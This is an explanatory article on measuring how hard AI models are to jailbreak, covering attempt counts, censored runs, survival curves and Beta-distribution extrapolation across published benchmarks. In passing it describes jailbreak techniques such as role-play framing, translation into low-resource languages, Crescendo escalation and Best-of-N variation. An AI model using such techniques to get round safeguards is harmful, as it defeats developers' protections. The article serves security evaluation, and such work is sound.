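# Measuring how many attempts it takes to jailbreak an AI model

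## What does it mean to count the attempts needed to break a model?

A jailbreak is a way of getting an AI model to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. Most jailbreaks target large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Anthropic, which develops Claude, describes jailbreaks as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards". Safeguards include training the model to refuse, separate programs that read messages and block some of them, monitoring, and the power to close an account. Companies, government institutes and academics test safeguards by attacking them. They used to report mainly whether they could break a model, but they increasingly report how many attempts it took or what those attempts cost.

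To see what goes into such a count, suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to write fake customer reviews. A tester wants a one-star review of a bakery she has never visited, to post under a false name. This review is her request, meaning the one harmful thing she wants from the model and the goal on which someone will score her. She asks for it plainly and the model refuses. She then tries an attack, which is a method or prompt template meant to make the model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Her attack asks for a scene from a play in which a character reads the review aloud. The attack is static if she settles the wording in advance and keeps to it, and adaptive if she rewrites it after seeing how the model responds.

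She tries three times. The first reply is another refusal. The second is a scene about a baker whose business suffers from spiteful reviews, but it doesn't include a review. In the third, the character reads out a complete review, ready to copy.

Each of these is an attempt, meaning one scored try at one request. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each reply counts as a success. A simple program that searches for phrases like "I can't help with that" would find none in the second reply and record a break on attempt two. A judge who looks for a usable review would record the break on attempt three.

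Real judges disagree by far more than that. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with 50 requests each. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. A keyword judge counted it as successful on 96.0% of requests, while a language model that graded how specific and convincing each answer was counted 2.7%. The researchers read one model's final replies and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. They had no human labels for individual replies, so they could not give an error rate for either judge. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, had labels from three human experts. Its rule-based judge agreed with the experts' majority label 56.0%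 of the time, and its two best language-model judges did so more than 90% of the time. The experts agreed with one another in about 95% of cases, so some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from ambiguous replies.

### Why a yes or a no stopped being enough

Chao and colleagues also define the tester's task formally. The tester looks for a prompt P, among all possible strings of text, for which the judge returns a yes when shown the model's reply to P and the harmful goal G. One working P satisfies this definition, whether the tester found it on the first attempt or the ten-thousandth.

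Such a verdict is useful as long as some models pass and others fail. Nearly all models now fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records successful jailbreaks of every system the institute tested. Some searches do find no jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, covers four leading models and reports no successful jailbreaks of two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But a longer or cleverer search might have found one.

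A yes-or-no verdict on whether a model can be broken hides how easily it breaks. This is easiest to see in prompt injection, a related attack in which hidden instructions in a web page or document hijack an AI agent that reads it. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan, which allowed up to 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave way 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, yet a yes-or-no verdict would label both models breakable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has also moved to grades. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, its draft scheme rates each jailbreak from zero to three on four components, one of which is how easy the jailbreak is to discover.

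The remaining question is how hard the model was to break. Security researchers have long asked this about computer systems. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder borrowed a principle from physical security called the work factor, which compares the work needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. That might be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million passwords a second would get through them all in under half a second.

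Saltzer and Schroeder added a caution that also applies to jailbreaks. The work factor of a password can be calculated because the attacker has a finite list to go through. Attackers can defeat many other mechanisms only by indirect strategies, such as searching for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably say in advance how long such a search will take. Someone attacking a language model has no list of 456,976 prompts that is sure to contain one that works, so researchers have to estimate the model's work factor by watching people or programs try to break it.

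*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes measuring security by the effort an attacker spends to breach a system. Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, but Littlewood and colleagues argued that time is the wrong measure for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody attacks can run for ever without a breach. They proposed two quantities, the mean effort to the next breach and the probability that the system resists an attack of a given effort. They defined effort broadly, to include money, elapsed time, the attacker's experience and anything learned by practising on another system. They also insisted that any such figure describes a system together with its "threatening environment", meaning the people who attack it and how they do so. A count of attempts is much narrower than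 effort in this sense, but a tester can read it from a log.

### Three measures from one set of results

Suppose the tester now has four requests, A to D, each for a different fake review. She makes five attempts at each, continuing even after one succeeds. The judge marks every reply.

| Request | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Attempt 5 | First success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
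| A | no | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |
| B | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| C | no | no | no | no | yes | 5 |
| D | no | no | no | yes | no | 4 |

The success rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that the judge counts as successful. Here that is 8 of 20, or 40%.

Success within k attempts is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a request succeeds. The table gives an estimate for each k up to five. Of the four requests, one was jailbroken on the first attempt (25%), two by the third (50%), and all four by the fifth (100%). These percentages mean little without k. Gray Swan's percentages are for success within 15 attempts. Subtracting them from 100% gives the second quantity Littlewood and colleagues proposed, the chance that the system resists a given effort.

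The expected number of attempts is the mean number up to and including the first success. Here it is (2 + 1 + 5 + 4) / 4 = 3. This is the mean effort to a breach, measured in attempts. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, calls it Average Queries to Jailbreak and offers it as a practical estimate of the effort an attack takes when a service limits how often a user can send queries.

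These measurements depend on when the tester stops. If she had stopped after four attempts, her run on request C would have been censored, meaning that it ended before any success, and she would know only that C takes more than four attempts. If she had instead moved on from each request after its first success, she would have made 12 attempts with 4 successes, a success rate of 33% per attempt, with the same model and the same replies.

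Most papers report an "attack success rate", or ASR, but the term covers at least two of these measures. *TEMPLATEFUZZ* divides successful queries by all queries submitted, which appears from its wording to be a rate per attempt. Nguyen and colleagues say ASR is commonly calculated by counting a request as broken if any of its replies passes the judge, which is success within k attempts. For the same results in the table above, one paper could report an ASR of 40% and another 100%.

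### What counts as one attempt

The table took for granted that everyone knows what an attempt is. In practice evaluators use at least four different units.

Some evaluations count prompts. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, which the company retired in January 2025, tried the same 1,000 human-written prompts once each on every model and ranked the models by how many replies broke the rules.

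Attempts are harder to count when an attack unfolds over several turns. Kumari's newspaper guide to jailbreaks, *Explained*, describes Crescendo, a technique that starts with harmless questions and gradually moves towards the forbidden one. Microsoft said that it could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. Such a conversation is one attempt if we count whole conversations, but as many as nine if we count each exchange.

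A third unit is the single reply. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, 50 requests in their original wording, with no attack. In the main benchmark, these plain requests had a success rate of zero under every judge. When the researchers drew 100 replies to each request at a common default temperature, the keyword judge found at least one success for all 50 requests, and the stricter language-model judge did for half of them. Some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject, so the 100% figure deserves little weight. The 50% figure is more credible, though nobody has checked that judge against human labels either. Each request took one attempt if a tester counts prompts, but up to 100 if the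 tester counts replies.

A measurement must also specify how many replies have to be harmful for a prompt to count as a jailbreak. *The Great Pretender* (2026) argues that the usual single query treats a prompt that works one time in ten like one that works every time. This happens only when the unreliable prompt succeeds on that query, but in a large collection many will. The paper instead counts a prompt as a jailbreak only if all k checks come back harmful. This is nearly the opposite of success within k attempts, where one success is enough, so raising k tends to raise that rate and lower the paper's.

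The fourth unit is the template, which is tested on many requests, so one attempt in this unit contains many attempts in the others. FAR.AI's testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks per model, 1,000 of them assembled at random and 500 with expert guidance. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), an attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity. A user could reuse such an attack for most requests in that domain. FAR.AI chose the three-quarters threshold, and other evaluators may choose a different one.

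An example shows how far the units diverge. The tester spends an afternoon trying three templates on each of ten requests for fake reviews, starting a fresh conversation each time. Each conversation has four prompts. She has the model reply once to each of the first three and five times to the last, which makes eight replies. The first template fails on every request. The second works on two requests. The earlier of these is the fourth on her list, and only the second of its five final replies is usable. The third template works on eight requests.

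| Unit | Total for the afternoon | Count at the first success |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 240 | 109 |
| Prompt | 120 | 56 |
| Conversation | 30 | 14 |
| Template (must work on more than three quarters of requests) | 3 | 3 |

The model broke after 109, 56, 14 or 3 attempts, depending on what counts as an attempt. A reader who sees one of these numbers without its unit could misjudge the difficulty by a factor of more than thirty.

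### The first public records

Researchers ran into this problem almost as soon as automated attacks appeared. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that reprints work from 2023, compares an early method that needed hundreds of thousands of queries to the target model with PAIR, which usually needed fewer than twenty. But PAIR uses a second language model to write its prompts, and the query count excludes that model's computation. In 2024 Chao and colleagues complained that existing papers "compute costs and success rates in incomparable ways", and built JailbreakBench partly to fix this.

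For each request, the benchmark stores the prompt that worked, the reply, the judge's verdict and the effort used. A sample record, for a request about a phishing email, lists 30 queries in the whole search and 5 to reach the jailbreak, along with the number of tokens (the word fragments models read and write) in the prompts and replies. The benchmark runs its models at temperature zero, where repeating a prompt gets practically the same reply, so the queries it counts are different prompts rather than repeated samples from one prompt.

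Even so, Chao and colleagues gave no average for handwritten attacks, or for attacks developed on one model and reused on another, because it was unclear how to count the queries behind them. For another attack, which tries random changes to a prompt, they reported an average of two queries on the model Vicuna and three on GPT-3.5. That attack begins with a template its inventors had already tuned by hand and a precomputed starting point for the random changes. The averages leave out the queries used to prepare these, so someone who had to begin without the template would need more.

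## How is the expected number of attempts calculated?

In the fake-review example, the tester could find the expected number of attempts by averaging, because all four requests eventually succeeded. Evaluators of real models seldom have such complete results, because they stop some runs at a limit before any attempt has worked. Against a strong model, every run may end that way. To calculate an expected number of attempts from incomplete results, evaluators need an assumption about how successes arise.

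### A constant chance per attempt

The simplest assumption is that every attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability, p, and that the result of one attempt has no effect on the next. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k, so

success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate this formula with p = 0.01. One attempt succeeds 1% of the time, but a series of 90 attempts contains at least one success about 60% of the time, even though the attack is no more likely to succeed on the ninetieth attempt than on the first.

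The first success falls on attempt n if n − 1 failures come before it, which happens with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) × p. Mathematicians call this the geometric distribution, and its mean is 1/p. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) derives the mean for a computer program that sometimes fails and that the user simply runs again. The same reasoning works for an attacker. Call the mean E. With probability p her first attempt succeeds, and she has used one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and she has used one attempt and is back where she began, with E more to expect. So

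E = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (1 + E),

and solving for E gives 1/p.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Expected attempts (mean) | Median | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 25 | 17 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 69 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 |

The median is the number of attempts by which half of all attackers have succeeded. At p = 0.04 it is 17, well below the mean of 25, because a minority of long searches pulls the mean up. About one attacker in twenty needs more than 73 attempts. An attacker limited to 25 attempts has a 64% chance of success. For any small p, the median is roughly 0.7 times the mean, and the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success is roughly three times the mean.

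Under this model, at p = 0.04, an attacker who has already failed 50 times still expects to need 25 more attempts. That is wrong if the attacker learns from her failures or if some requests are much harder than others. The model fits best when a program sends many randomly altered versions of one request until one works, an attack known as Best-of-N. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, treat each such attempt as a fresh draw of the altered prompt, the AI model's reply and the judge's verdict. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, likewise assumes that the probability that all N random variations of a single request fail falls exponentially with N, but leaves out adaptive attacks such as PAIR.

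### Runs that end without a success

Suppose an evaluator makes ten runs at one request, with a limit of 50 attempts per run. Six runs succeed, on attempts 3, 5, 8, 12, 20 and 30. The other four fail all 50 attempts, so they are censored. She could calculate an average in at least three ways.

| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average the successful runs only | 78 / 6 | 13 |
| Count each failed run as 50 attempts | 278 / 10 | 27.8 |
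| Divide all attempts by all successes | 278 / 6 | 46.3 |

If the chance of success per attempt, p, is constant, she should report an expected 46.3 attempts. This estimate uses the value of p that makes her results most probable. A run that succeeds on attempt 8 has probability (1 − p)^7 × p, and a run that fails 50 times has probability (1 − p)^50. Multiplying the probabilities of all ten runs gives p^6 × (1 − p)^272, because the 278 attempts contain 6 successes and 272 failures. This product is largest where 6/p = 272/(1 − p), which gives p = 6/278, or about 2.2%. The expected number of attempts is 1/p = 278/6, or about 46.3.

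The product depends only on the total numbers of successes and failures, not on how they fell across the ten runs. Feng and colleagues rely on the same property when they estimate a request's chance of success from those two counts alone. The result also makes sense without the algebra. Every attempt has chance p, whichever run it belongs to, and stopping after a success doesn't change the attempts already made, so over many runs the number of successes is about p times the number of attempts. In the fake-review example, every run ended in a success, so dividing 12 attempts by 4 successes gave the same answer as the ordinary average.

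Averaging only the successful runs underestimates the expected number of attempts because it leaves out the runs that lasted longest. With a limit of 50 attempts, the average can never exceed 50, however hard the model is to break. If p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, were one in a million, successful runs would be almost equally likely to end on any of the 50 attempts. Their average would be close to 25.5, while the true mean would be a million.

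Counting a failed run as 50 attempts has the same problem, because no run can count for more than 50. The figure of 27.8 is a sound estimate of how many attempts a run uses on average if everyone gives up at 50, but it is too low as an estimate of 1/p, and making more runs doesn't fix this. If p were 6/278, then over thousands of runs the successes-only average would settle near 21 and the average with failures counted as 50 would settle near 31.

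Biroli ran into this problem with real models because some requests produced fewer than three jailbreaks, too few to fit separately. Biroli therefore fitted one set of parameters to all the requests at once and treated those that no variation had jailbroken as censored observations. Averaging only the requests that could be fitted separately would have left out the most resistant ones and made the models look easier to jailbreak than they were.

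### When nothing works

If no attempt succeeds, dividing attempts by successes means dividing by zero. An evaluator can still work out how large p might plausibly be, because a long row of failures would be unlikely if p were large. She looks for the p at which n failures in a row would have a probability of only 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the adverse event being studied. When n is above about 30, 3/n approximates the limit well, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who might conclude too much from not yet having seen a particular complication.

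If all n jailbreak attempts fail, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, is below about 3/n, so the expected number of attempts is above about n/3. If p were any higher, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. After 50 failures in a row, the tester can claim only that p is below about 6% and that the expected number of attempts is above about 17.

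Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety benchmarks. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful reply to any of them, its rate of harmful replies is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. But a model with a true rate of one in a thousand would still have a 59.4% chance of giving none. To bring that chance below 5%, an evaluator would need about 2,995 prompts. The same number appears in the last column of the first table above, because 2,995 attempts at p = 0.001 have a 95% chance of producing a success.

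The rule of three assumes that the n attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Attempts by a skilled person usually aren't independent. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each shaped by the reply to the one before, has carried out one trial. With n = 1 the exact formula gives an upper limit of 0.95, so a single failed campaign rules out only success rates above 95%. To get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and use nothing learned in the first campaign.

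Even fixed lists contain fewer independent attempts than prompts, because their makers often write many variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results for prompts that share a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 520 prompts then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on p rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur warns that putting the reduced n into the formula gives only a rough guide, and recommends modeling the correlation statistically where it matters.

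The bound also depends on the judge and on the choice of attacks. If the judge misses half of all successes, zero recorded successes in n attempts limits the true rate to about 6/n instead of 3/n. A thousand failed role-play prompts put no limit on how often a translation attack would work.

### How many successes a precise estimate needs

Once there are some successes, the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many there are. In n attempts the evaluator expects np successes, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). When p is small, this is close to the square root of the number of successes, so the relative error is about one divided by that square root. With 100 successes the relative error is about 10%, even if they took a thousand times as many attempts.

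A 95% range extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. For an estimate within 20% of the truth, the evaluator needs 1.96/√s = 0.2, where s is the number of successes, so s = 96. The expected number of attempts needed to collect 96 successes is 2,400 at p = 0.04 and 96,000 at p = 0.001, and a judge would have to score every reply.

The ten runs above had only six successes, so the relative error is about 41%, and a 95% range for the expected number of attempts is roughly 20 to 120. The incorrect figure of 27.8 lies inside this range, so these runs are too few to show that it is too low. More runs would narrow the range around the true value, but the average that counts each failed run as 50 attempts would stay too low.

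Telling two models apart takes even more attempts, because both estimates have errors. In Kaur's example, a tester wants to detect a halving of the rate, from 1% to 0.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with the usual two-sided test, the tester would need about 4,670 prompts for each model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, even a more lenient one-sided test would detect the difference only 22.6% of the time.

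Evaluators can make fewer attempts by extrapolating, but this requires more assumptions. Feng and colleagues made 100 attempts per request and predicted the share of requests that would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. They assumed that the chance of success varies across requests according to a particular type of distribution, and they caution that the fitted values may change with a different set of requests.

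### Survival curves

An evaluator who doubts that p is constant can instead plot the share of runs that remain unbroken after each attempt. Medical researchers call this kind of plot a survival curve and use it to show the share of patients still alive after a treatment. The standard way to draw one from censored data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, published in 1958. At each attempt number, the evaluator counts the runs still going (n) and the runs that succeed on that attempt (d), then multiplies the previous value of the curve by 1 − d/n. The fraction d/n estimates the hazard, the chance that an attempt succeeds given that all earlier attempts in its run failed. In the constant-chance model, the hazard is p at every attempt.

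For the ten runs above, the curve starts at 1. On attempt 3, one of the ten runs succeeds, and the curve falls to 0.9. On attempt 5, one of the remaining nine succeeds, and the curve falls to 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.8. It falls by another 0.1 on each of attempts 8, 12, 20 and 30, then stays at 0.4 until the limit. The curve reaches one half on attempt 20, so the median is 20 by the usual convention. The constant-chance model, with p = 6/278, gives a median of 32.

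The median doesn't depend on what would have happened after attempt 50. To calculate a mean, the evaluator would have to assume how many more attempts were needed in the four runs that hadn't succeeded by then. Without that assumption, she can still calculate the area under the curve up to attempt 50, which statisticians call the restricted mean. Here it is 27.8, the average number of attempts used when each run is stopped at 50 if it hasn't already succeeded. If fewer than half of the runs had succeeded, she could report only that the median was above 50.

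So far the curve has simply been the share of runs still unbroken, because every failed run stopped at the same limit. The Kaplan–Meier method becomes useful when runs stop at different points. Suppose the run that succeeded on attempt 12 had instead ended after attempt 10 because the provider closed the tester's account. It counts as unbroken through attempt 10 and then drops out of the calculation. The curve stays at 0.7 after attempt 8, falls to 0.58 on attempt 20, when one of the six remaining runs succeeds, and falls to 0.47 on attempt 30. The median is now 30. This calculation assumes the interrupted run would have continued like the others. If testers tend to abandon runs that look hopeless, the curve will make the model look easier to break than it is.

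A survival curve also helps an evaluator check whether p is constant. In the ten original runs, attempts 1 to 25 had 5 successes in 173 tries (2.9%), while attempts 26 to 50 had 1 success in 105 tries (1.0%). p appears to fall, but the evidence is weak because, with only six successes, a constant p would produce at most one late success about a quarter of the time.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale. The researchers used TAP, an automated attack that refines its prompts step by step. Of its 477 successes against Claude Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and the researchers describe successful jailbreaks as front-loaded. Whether the hazard fell depends on the number of runs. If there were 500, a constant chance of about one half per step would produce much the same pattern, because few runs would be left for the later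 steps. If there were 5,000, then 4,753 would remain after the first step, and a constant chance would give about 235 successes at the second step alone. All the later steps together produced only 230, so the hazard would have fallen. To tell whether it fell, an evaluator has to divide the successes at each step by the number of runs still going, as the Kaplan–Meier method does.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applies survival analysis to jailbreaks of AI agents that can use software tools. For each harmful task, one language model wrote up to ten multi-step strategies. A second model then tried to get the agent to carry out the steps in a conversation of at most ten turns. Each strategy counts as one attempt, which succeeds if a judge finds that the agent completed every step. The researchers stopped testing a task after the first success and treated tasks where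 all ten strategies failed as censored. They plotted Kaplan–Meier curves for five models from 2025, inverted to show the share of tasks already jailbroken.

Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery summarizes each curve as one number, the sum of its heights at strategies one to ten. This equals the average of the scores for individual tasks. A task jailbroken on the third strategy scores 8, because it counts as jailbroken at each of strategies 3 to 10, and a task that is never jailbroken scores 0. A model that was always jailbroken by the first strategy would score 10. Two models with the same final success rate can have different scores if one is jailbroken sooner. The score can only be interpreted alongside the limit on strategies, since a longer series allows a higher maximum.

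Qwen3-Next had the lowest expected number of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest. The test's 176 prompts were four versions of each of 44 tasks, so they are probably less independent than the standard formula for the confidence intervals assumes. If so, the true intervals are wider.

Talokar and colleagues also compared hazards between languages. A hazard ratio of 0.5 for Telugu against English would mean that, among tasks not yet jailbroken, a strategy in Telugu has half the chance of success as one in English. For Qwen3-Next, the 95% range for this ratio was 0.44 to 0.74. The researchers suspect that much of the difference arose because the agent used its tools badly in Telugu and so failed tasks it hadn't refused. A jailbreak can therefore take more attempts because the model is less capable, as well as because it is better protected.

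Reporting a single hazard ratio means assuming that the ratio stays the same from the first attempt to the last. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) tested this assumption in *Time-To-Inconsistency*. They pressured nine models to abandon a correct answer and recorded the turn at which each first gave a wrong one, with conversations censored after eight turns. The same statistical methods apply when the event is a jailbreak instead of a wrong answer. Over 36,951 turns, the assumption failed for key measures of how far a conversation had drifted in meaning. When it fails, a single hazard ratio averages over early attempts, where two conditions may differ greatly, and later ones, where they may hardly differ.

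## What can an average number of attempts hide?

The constant-chance model describes repeated attempts at one request. A benchmark contains many requests, some much harder than others, and the hardest few can almost entirely determine the average number of attempts.

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on the same number of requests, ten each. Each attempt against Model A succeeds with probability p = 0.1, so every request takes 10 attempts on average. For Model B, nine requests have p = 0.5 and take 2 attempts on average, while the tenth has p = 0.001 and takes 1,000. Model B's mean across the ten requests is (9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8 attempts.

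By this measure, Model B is about ten times harder to break. But if the evaluator makes the same number of attempts at each request, 45% of attempts succeed against Model B and 10% against Model A, which makes Model B look more than four times easier. Both calculations are correct, but a single request dominates Model B's mean. That request takes 1,000 of the 1,018 attempts needed on average for the whole list, and without it the mean would be 2.

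The two measures can disagree because the mean of 1/p is at least as large as 1 divided by the mean of p. For example, two requests with p = 0.5 need 2 attempts each. If p falls to 0.1 for one and rises to 0.9 for the other, the average p is still 0.5, but the requests now need 10 and 1.1 attempts, a mean of 5.6. The harder request adds 8 attempts, while the easier one saves less than 1 because no request can take fewer than one attempt. The two quantities are equal only if p is the same for every request, as it is for Model A. For Model B, 1 divided by the mean of p is 2.2.

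A request with p = 0 never succeeds, so its expected number of attempts is infinite. The mean for any list that contains it is also infinite, even if every other request succeeds on the first attempt.

Variation between requests also makes it unreliable to divide total attempts by total successes, an estimate that works when p is constant. Suppose the evaluator stops each run at its first success or at a fixed limit. Over many repetitions, the estimate for Model B would settle near 7 with a limit of 50 attempts, near 12 with a limit of 100 and near 68 with a limit of 1,000. The estimate for Model A would be 10 at every limit, so a limit of 50 would make Model B look easier to break.

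Mistakes by the judge matter most for the hardest requests. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of refusals as successes, a request that the model always refuses will appear to be broken after about 100 attempts. Biroli had two automated judges score the same replies, and one flagged 4.4% as unsafe while the other flagged 0.3%. In a blind human audit of replies from one small model, 14% of the replies flagged by the first judge were harmful, compared with 79% of those flagged by the second. With stricter verdicts, no attempt succeeded on up to 43 of the 400 requests.

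### Why later attempts succeed less often

The hazard can fall from one attempt to the next even if each request's p stays constant. If a tester picks one of Model B's ten requests at random, her first attempt has a 45% chance of success. If she fails nine times, she has almost certainly picked the hard request, and her tenth attempt has only about a 1% chance. Her chance falls even though the model hasn't changed and she hasn't run out of ideas. Differences in difficulty between requests may partly explain why the jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 were front-loaded.

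Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same effect in jailbreak data on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B. They used 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. For each request, the chance that all k attempts fail fell exponentially with k, as the constant-chance model predicts. For most of the models, the average over all requests fell much more slowly, roughly as a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts divides the remaining failures by the same factor. A few requests with very low p caused the slowdown. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts.

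*Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) derives both patterns from one assumption about the hardest cases. The average failure rate falls exponentially if p has a minimum above zero, and as a power law if p is arbitrarily close to zero in some cases.

### When the mean is infinite without an unbreakable request

To describe how p varies across requests, statisticians often use the Beta distribution. It has two parameters, a and b, and its density is proportional to

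p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1).

The average p is a/(a + b). The parameter a controls how many requests are nearly unbreakable. When a is below 1, the density grows without limit as p approaches zero.

To find the mean number of attempts, multiply the density by 1/p and integrate over all values of p. Multiplying by 1/p lowers the exponent of p from a − 1 to a − 2, and the integral near zero is then finite only if a is greater than 1. In that case,

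mean of 1/p = (a + b − 1) / (a − 1).

If a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite. Each row of the following table describes a population of requests in which 10% of attempts succeed on average.

| a | b | Average p | Mean attempts | Success within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 180 | 10% | 10.5 | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 18 | 10% | 19 | 97.6% |
| 1.1 | 9.9 | 10% | 100 | 92.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 10% | infinite | 79.8% |

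In the last row, every request has p above zero, so its expected number of attempts is finite, and so is the mean for any finite list of requests. But the mean doesn't converge as the evaluator adds requests, because she eventually adds one hard enough to pull it up again. If a developer published an average of 300 attempts for a model like this, that figure would describe the requests that happened to be on the list, and another list of the same length from the same source could give 3,000. Even when a is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite, so the usual margin of error doesn't apply.

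### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Feng and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to real jailbreak data. They used the same 159 HarmBench requests and three automated attacks. One attack makes random changes to the letters of a request, and the other two use language models trained to write jailbreaks. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both well behind the most capable models by 2026. Two judges scored the replies. One was a classifier supplied with HarmBench, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini following written rules. This gave twelve combinations of attack, target and judge.

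For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts at every request, which gave them a reliable success rate within 1,000 attempts. They then tried to predict this rate from 100 attempts per request, drawn at random from the 10,000.

The simplest prediction comes from putting each request's observed success rate into the constant-chance formula. This method treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, although its p might be 0.005. Feng and colleagues instead chose the values of a and b that made the observed success counts most probable. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is roughly proportional to N^(−a) when N is large. To predict the share after N attempts, they therefore multiplied the share still unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^a. If 20% of requests remain unbroken after 100 attempts and a is 0.5, the prediction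 for 1,000 attempts is 20% × (0.1)^0.5, or 6.3%.

The results for the random-letters attack show how much this improves the prediction.

| Target | Judge | Fitted a | Simplest prediction | Beta prediction | Actual success within 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | 0.37 | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.31 | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench classifier | 0.81 | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
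| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.54 | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% |

The second row contains the largest error of the twelve combinations, 6.05 percentage points. Nine of the twelve predictions were too low, so the errors mostly made the models look safer than they were. The method needs few requests. With a random 80 of the 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 it rose to 2.9.

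In ten of the twelve combinations, the fitted value of a was below 1, which implies an infinite mean number of attempts. Both exceptions involved an attack trained on a model closely related to the target. One had a = 1.01 and b = 0.77, which implies a mean of 78 attempts, but if a were 1.02, the mean would be about 40. No realistic experiment could measure a precisely enough to distinguish 1.01 from 1.02.

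The Beta distribution is an approximation. Nine combinations passed a statistical test of fit, one was marginal and two failed. Feng and colleagues report that the poor fits were either borderline or had too many requests that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded. They also propose a version in which some requests have p = 0, so that the success rate within N attempts levels off below 100%. However, a hundred attempts are too few to distinguish a request with p = 0 from one with p = 0.0001.

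Biroli disputes the shape of the distribution near zero. He assumes that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, which leaves fewer nearly unbreakable requests than a Beta distribution with its power-law tail. For two small Qwen models, he used up to 100 variations of each request to predict the share of requests still unbroken after as many as 10,000 variations. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with about 1.7 and 1.9 for those from a Beta distribution. The attack added random noise to the models' internal representation of the text, so the result may not apply to every method that Feng and colleagues tested.

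Under Biroli's assumption, the mean is always finite. His fitted values for the larger Qwen model imply a median of about 80 attempts per request and a mean of about 380. Whether the mean is finite therefore depends on the shape of the distribution at very low p, where evaluators observe the fewest successes.

### When attempts are not independent

Both methods assume that repeated attempts at a request are independent. Feng and colleagues made sure of this by running each attempt separately, so their accurate predictions support the Beta distribution but don't test independence. An attacker who learns from each refusal would break the assumption.

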